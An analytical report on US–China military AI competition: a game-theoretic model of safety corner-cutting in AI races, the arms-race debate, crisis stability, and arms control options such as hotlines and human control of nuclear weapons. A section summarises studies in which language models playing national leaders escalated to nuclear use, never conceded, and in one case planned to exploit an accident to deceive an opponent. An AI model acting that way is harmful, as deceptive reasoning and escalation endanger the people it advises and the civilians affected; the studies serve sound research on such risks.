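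- **Safety, s.** Each team chooses a level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- **Enmity, e.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

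Suppose two teams both choose safety s, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each has a 50% chance of winning. One team then reduces its safety by a tiny amount, d.

The team now wins whenever it would have lost by less than d. For two random numbers between 0 and m, the chance of such a narrow loss is about d/m. In those cases the winner's AI works with probability s, whichever team wins, and the team values its own success by e more than its rival's. Its expected gain is therefore about d × s × e / m.

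The team also pays a price. In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by d, so the expected loss is d/2. The team keeps cutting corners as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when the two are equal:

s × e / m = 1/2, which gives s = m / (2e).

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. The result matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for n teams, s = m/(en).

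With m = 0.5 and e = 1, safety is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. Reducing safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, and the expected loss is half of 0.01, also 0.005, so the team has no reason to reduce safety further. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk of disaster falls to 50%. With five teams and e = 1, safety would be 0.1. More competitors make this kind of race more dangerous, although the Pentagon's wish for several competing suppliers makes sense for a buyer.

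### Knowing more about the other side

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. In one version, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In another, everyone knows everything. Putting m = 0.5 and two teams into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% |
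| Only their own capability | 83% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 83% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, which surprised the model's authors. But once teams know their own capability, learning about the rival's can reduce the risk, as it does in the last column. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes big risks to avoid losing, although its rival may be just as weak. If both capabilities are public, a team with a clear lead can be careful without falling behind.

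A narrow lead offers much less protection. When everything is public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.1 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.2. Public rankings that put Chinese models about three months behind American ones may therefore encourage both sides to hurry. They could also calm American officials who had feared that China was already ahead. Outsiders know still less about military AI, because they can count ships and aircraft but can't measure the quality of an algorithm. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the think tank CNAS, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that two militaries might have to fight to learn whose drone-swarm software was better.

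### What shared research does in the model

Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries as one way to build trust and so reduce enmity. They did not consider what happens if sharing also makes rivals more alike, so the following application is this report's own.

If a shared discovery adds the same amount to both teams' capability, the risk doesn't change, because only the difference between them matters. But published papers and open-weight models usually help the weaker team more. Suppose they narrow the range m from 0.5 to 0.25 while enmity stays at 1. Safety then falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the risk of disaster rises from 75% to 87.5%. If sharing also halves enmity, safety returns to 0.25. Sharing makes the race safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the range does.

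In AI, the United States and China may have ended up with the worse combination: papers, open models and distillation have helped to keep their developers close together, while relations between their governments have become more hostile. Less sharing would not necessarily make the race safer. Suppose export controls raised the lead, m, from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raised enmity, e, from 0.5 to 0.75. Safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. These numbers are invented, because nobody can measure m or e for real countries, but the example illustrates how a policy can increase a lead and still make a race more dangerous.

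The model fits the competition to build the most powerful AI better than it fits most military buying. In the model, the race ends when one competitor wins, and a disaster ruins everyone. An army that buys unreliable drones mainly harms itself and the people near them, so it has its own reasons to test them, and it can buy better ones the next year.

Still, some leaders describe their choice in terms close to the model's. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, Hegseth stated that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people want. The Pentagon has also ordered deep cuts to its operational testing office, though fear of China may not be the reason, since the administration was cutting staff in many other places too.

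### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre accepts that military competition in AI is dangerous but argues that it is not an arms race. As Kot explains, Scharre reserves that term for two or more countries increasing their military spending at abnormal rates, as Britain and Germany did before 1914, and does not apply it to ordinary modernization. Scharre also quotes Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, who said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it".

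Scharre held the same view in late 2025. According to the summary of his interview with Rodriguez, AI makes up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and the contest with China is an "adoption competition". In such a competition, the side that works out how to use the technology should do better than the side that gets it first. Horowitz and Ding make similar arguments about organizational change and the spread of technology.

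The 2027 budget request would multiply funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group by about 240 in a single year, which is clearly an abnormal rate. But Congress seems unlikely to approve most of that money, and the Senate's regular bill has only $3 billion for the group, so the request may not overturn the 1% figure.

Adding the $4.2 billion requested for AI computing and $1.5 billion for shared data and software tools brings the total to just under $9 billion. That is a little over 1% of the administration's request for research, development and procurement, and a smaller share of the whole defence budget. The estimate is rough because it counts the group's spending on airframes and motors as AI and omits the AI inside missiles, ships and intelligence programmes. It suggests that Scharre's figure was still reasonable for the money Congress is likely to approve, but would be far too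 low if Congress approved the full request.

Spending growth is closer to Scharre's test than share of the budget is, and American spending on some AI programmes, including the shared tools, is growing very quickly. But an arms race requires at least two countries, and China publishes no total for military AI spending. The value of the PLA's published AI contracts rose by 12.5% in a year, which is fast but not extraordinary. Secret spending could be growing at a very different rate. Public evidence suggests that the United States may be starting a build-up of autonomous weapons, but nobody has shown that the two countries are in an arms race in the narrow sense.

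Many people use the term more loosely. Hegseth says that military AI "is going to be a race" in which speed wins. *The US Factor* refers throughout to an AI arms race and warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear a race in autonomous weapons. They also expect governments to try to keep AI experts, data and chips from their rivals, which would harm civilian research. The chip controls and proposed bans on joint research suggest that this part of their warning was sound, whether or not a weapons race follows.

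Kot agrees with Scharre about the spending but defends "arms race" as a metaphor for competition that grows out of mutual fear. The writer Justin Sherman objects that AI is a collection of technologies that researchers in many countries develop together, so a contest between two states is the wrong picture. Kot replies that states can reshape that cooperation through subsidies and export controls, and they have clearly done so. But this shows only that governments compete, not that they compete mainly in weapons, which is what most readers will take an arms race to mean.

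Calling the competition an arms race may have practical effects. Bode reviews scholars who think that talk of an arms race draws attention away from cooperation and from every country except the great powers. Scharre mainly worries that believing in a race could make militaries cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. He does worry about one kind of race, a competition in speed, in which each military gives machines more decisions because its opponent might do so first. That could happen without any unusual rise in spending.

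"Adoption competition" describes what both militaries are doing at present better than "arms race" does. The competition would be less alarming if each side could see the other's progress, but training and reorganization are harder to observe than new ships. American analysts can use the PLA's published requests for AI to learn what its officers want, and Chinese analysts can use the Pentagon's user counts to learn how many people have logged in, but neither source shows how well the other side would fight.

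## What military AI does to crisis stability, and which agreements could limit the danger

Countries can compete over weapons for decades without fighting, but in a crisis their leaders may have only days or hours to avoid a war. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation expects to gain much by striking first or escalating before the other does. It can fail even without an arms race. If two rivals with small, unchanging arsenals kept all their missiles in the open, each might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. The United States and the Soviet Union ran an enormous arms race, but both had submarines that could strike back after almost any attack.

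Claims about how AI affects crisis stability rest mostly on argument and simulation, because there is no public record of a crisis between nuclear powers in which both sides' staffs relied on AI.

### Less time to decide

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, one after another. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, ignored procedure and called it a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether a military AI system would allow that kind of disobedience.

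AI could leave an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position less time to judge whether a warning is false. Maven has already made target processing much faster. If one side can attack a missile launcher within minutes of spotting it, the other has a reason to fire its missiles sooner, and neither side may have time to check a doubtful report.

But faster software can also give leaders more time to think. If it sorts warning data in one minute instead of ten, they gain nine minutes. A program that compared the satellites' report with radar might also have immediately rejected the false alarm caused by sunlight. The benefit depends largely on how commanders use the extra time, and a military that fears a faster rival will be tempted to act sooner instead.

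### Systems that fail in unfamiliar places

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI often does much worse when conditions change, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. A weapon trained on pictures of many climates might still do badly in East Asia because engineers tested it only in temperate parts of Europe. Gupta's warship detector had the same weakness, which in a crisis could lead to sinking the wrong ship.

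People make these mistakes too. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer records showed it climbing. Software that alerted them to the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

A general who doubts a new system may be less eager to start a war with it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear instead that governments will overestimate AI and, less plausibly, that they will even seek out conflicts in which to test it.

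### Misread signals

In a crisis, countries communicate partly through what their forces do. A ship may turn back to show restraint or fire a warning shot to show resolve. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI system on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or advises soldiers to do so. Decision-support systems could make similar mistakes on a larger scale, particularly in a military such as the PLA, which has little combat data for training software to interpret an opponent's moves.

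Fujimoto and Benz cite policy researcher Chris Meserole's argument that it would be very difficult to calm a rival who had mistaken an AI accident for aggression. Governments normally settle such misunderstandings with evidence. If engineers cannot explain why a system fired, their government cannot convincingly promise that the accident will not happen again.

Decision-support systems could also reduce misunderstanding. An anxious staff tends to look for signs of an attack, but software can just as easily search for signs that the other side is not preparing one, such as normal fuel deliveries and soldiers still on leave. The buyer has to ask for that feature, however, and the PLA's published requests are mostly about finding and tracking things.

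### Finding hidden nuclear forces

A country that can always strike back has little reason to fire first. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles provide much of this assurance because they are hard to find. The PLA's many requests for help in recognizing submarines by sonar are therefore worrying. However, its sensors near Taiwan would probably find mainly American attack submarines, because the missile submarines can stay far out in the ocean.

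Submarine detection has to be extremely good before it threatens a large fleet. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and sinking any one submarine. A country with two at sea would lose both 25% of the time, but a country with eight would lose them all only 0.4% of the time. If the chance rises to 90%, the smaller fleet would be wiped out 81% of the time and the larger one 43%. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. China has fewer missile submarines than the United States, so the same improvement in sensors would threaten it more.

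These invented numbers apply only if the attacker's success against one submarine does not affect its chances against another. A breakthrough that made the ocean easier to see through would expose them all at once. AI could also help submarines hide, for instance by predicting where the water bends sound away from enemy sensors. If a government still lost confidence that its submarines could stay hidden, it might put its land-based missiles on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

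### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when playing national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games among three models. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the computer replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to that model. The games lasted 329 turns in all.

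| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went at least as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Win rate without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Win rate with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The first three rows show shares of each model's games, counting both sides when it played itself. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents that made an already extreme choice worse.

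No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game that had one. This supports the concern about shorter decision times, although the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

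Some models tried to exploit accidents. After one, Gemini reasoned that the accident "has likely convinced Beta that I am more risk-prone than I actually am" and planned to use that impression to keep territory.

The models may have refused to concede partly because, under the rules, every game had a winner and giving up territory brought a player closer to defeat. Real leaders can sometimes give ground and still claim success. Twenty-one games are also too few to tell much about small differences between the models.

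### A larger test with single questions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on many more cases, but with one question at a time. The researchers work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that makes AI for the military. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team put different countries in the leader's place and sometimes added a sentence about a threat to national survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for 380,560 answers in all.

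In the escalation scenarios, models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Together, these rates are well below the 40% that random choice would produce.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek, the model the PLA names most often in its requests, did so on 42%. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

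The models' answers also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

The two studies' nuclear rates differ partly because the studies measure nuclear use differently. Payne counted a game if a model used nuclear weapons at any point, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to about a 28% chance over 16 turns. The rest of the gap is probably because, in Payne's games, a crisis builds against an opponent that also refuses to back down.

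### What the games cannot show about commanders

Neither study shows what a real commander would do with a model's advice. Commanders have colleagues, allies and families, and can ask for more information before they decide. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, but they cite an earlier US–China war game, without nuclear options, in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts.

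A fixed list of options can also keep models from giving better advice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. The tests were in English and used models that their American developers have since replaced. A military system with its own instructions and classified documents might behave differently.

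The inconsistency is still a useful warning to staffs that already use such models. An officer who dislikes a model's recommendation can ask again and may get a different one. The record would then show that the AI had supported the decision, even though the officer had chosen which answer to keep.

### Which limits would survive suspicion?

An agreement that depends on keeping AI out of military hands is unlikely to succeed, because most of the technology is dual-use. Agreements about how militaries behave are more promising. A government would have its own reasons to comply with some of these even if it suspected the other side of cheating, which makes a lack of inspections less harmful.

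### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of this commitment, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

This limit suits civilian technology because it applies to a decision, wherever the software came from. Most leaders also have reasons to respect it, since few want a machine to start a nuclear war. But a government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike might reason differently. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system to ensure it could retaliate if that happened.

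Outsiders cannot strictly verify human control. Each side could describe its launch procedures or let the other watch an exercise, but it could use different procedures in a war. The 2024 commitment also does not cover warning and advice, where language models are most likely to be used, so a human who had only one minute to approve a model's recommendation would still technically be in control.

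Trump and Xi appear to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only detailed account comes from the American side, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, first described an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

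The broader version of the agreement could forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrower version would allow thousands of drones to do so as long as a human had ordered the operation. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

### Testing standards

Both militaries benefit if their own weapons work, so each has a reason to test them whatever the other does. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office suggest that this incentive has limits, but a shared standard could help officials who want more testing argue for it.

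Much of the testing method is already public because civilian developers use it. The two governments could agree, for example, on how to measure false alarms without revealing what their radars can see. Anyone can test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek, but outsiders cannot test a classified targeting system and would have to trust a summary from its owner.

Sharing good tests may also improve a rival's weapons, but it can still be worthwhile when the rival's mistakes endanger everyone. In the 1960s, American officials publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install its own.

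Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would cover commercial models, including some that armed forces later adopt, but not what a military adds to them.

### Hotlines and the new incident channel

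A hotline does not restrict any technology, so it does not matter where the software came from. It also needs no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides discussed AI again alongside trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

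The American and Chinese announcements were nearly identical except for the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. This difference is harmless, but it shows how easily two governments can give different accounts of the same meeting.

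The larger gaps are practical, because public statements in mid-November did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A line between finance officials might work if a commercial model attacks a bank, but if a drone fires on a ship, the message has to reach military commanders within minutes.

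A government calling to explain an accidental attack also needs the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a government that answers may doubt that the attack was an accident, especially if it suspects the caller of planning to profit from it. Gemini generated such a plan in Payne's game. If governments agreed beforehand to preserve and share some of a system's records, the explanation would be more believable, although a government could still forge them.

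Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, so practical arrangements for the channel look more achievable than limits on AI.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The UN has held talks on autonomous weapons for about 13 years under a convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 countries wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a report in the Guardian.

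Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the members agreed to keep talking until 2028. They are now supposed "to elaborate by consensus" an agreement that may impose no legal duties. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*.

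Members have also never agreed on what to regulate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the American definition covers any weapon that can find and attack targets without further human action, which could include old naval mines. China's much narrower definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop and that learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it has.

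Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose to define the weapons by how they behave. Their rules would apply to any system that needs modern machine learning to function and that helps to choose targets or use force, even if it only advises a human. This definition suits technology from civilian research, because a commercial model would fall under the rules once a military used it for targeting. The rules would also cover Maven, so the United States is unlikely to agree to them.

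Limits on autonomy are especially hard to verify because autonomy may be just a software setting. An inspector can count drones, but the owner can install new software the next day. Cheating would also give a country an advantage in a war, because a drone that needs no pilot can keep attacking when an enemy jams its radio link. Rules about visible behaviour, such as keeping armed drones a certain distance from the other side's ships, would be easier to check with radar and satellites.

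The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty for autonomous weapons might influence them over time, but it would not bind them.

### Checks on chips and large training runs

Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can photograph the power lines. Inspectors could compare the number of chips with sales records, measure electricity use and perhaps install devices that record large training runs.

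These checks would fall mostly on civilian companies, which carry out the largest training runs. A military can download a finished model and adapt it with very little computing, so limits on large runs would miss much of the work of adapting AI for military use. The sixteen H100s that one PLA laboratory requested would use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest checking the computing used for military AI and leaving civilian projects alone. They think more computing may increase certain risks more predictably in military systems than in general ones, and they propose experiments to test this. Under their plan, governments would first have to declare which computers were military. A dishonest government could train its model in a commercial data centre and move it later.

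If more computing meant better weapons, both countries would also gain by cheating, so neither could rely on the other's goodwill. Relations over chips are already poor. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China would have good reason to fear that a list of its chips would help the United States choose the next restriction.

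### Should AI researchers help to build arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that has long worked on nuclear monitoring. They argue that diplomats know how to negotiate limits but cannot by themselves define or measure the dangers of advanced AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role. They point to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

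Researchers have solved difficult inspection problems before. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked almost the same from outside. Scientists developed equipment that inspectors could use to tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. There is no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers can examine a neural network's inner workings, but they cannot yet prove to a suspicious government that it will behave safely in a war.

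The main objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits it cannot check, and that close inspection would reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this and compare military AI with biological weapons, which governments banned by treaty without an inspection system. Countries will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot verify, but they may not keep it. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty.

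Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent, but an urgent problem can still be impossible to inspect. Their case for research is stronger, because nobody can know in advance which limits researchers could learn to check. They accept that the time for formal AI arms control may not have come, but they see transparency and cooperation as useful before then.

The objection also has much less force against hotlines, testing and human control of nuclear weapons, because each country gains from these even if the other cheats. AI researchers could help now, for example by working out which records a drone should keep so that its owner could later show a rival that an attack was an accident. Engineers in both countries could develop much of this record-keeping on civilian drones.
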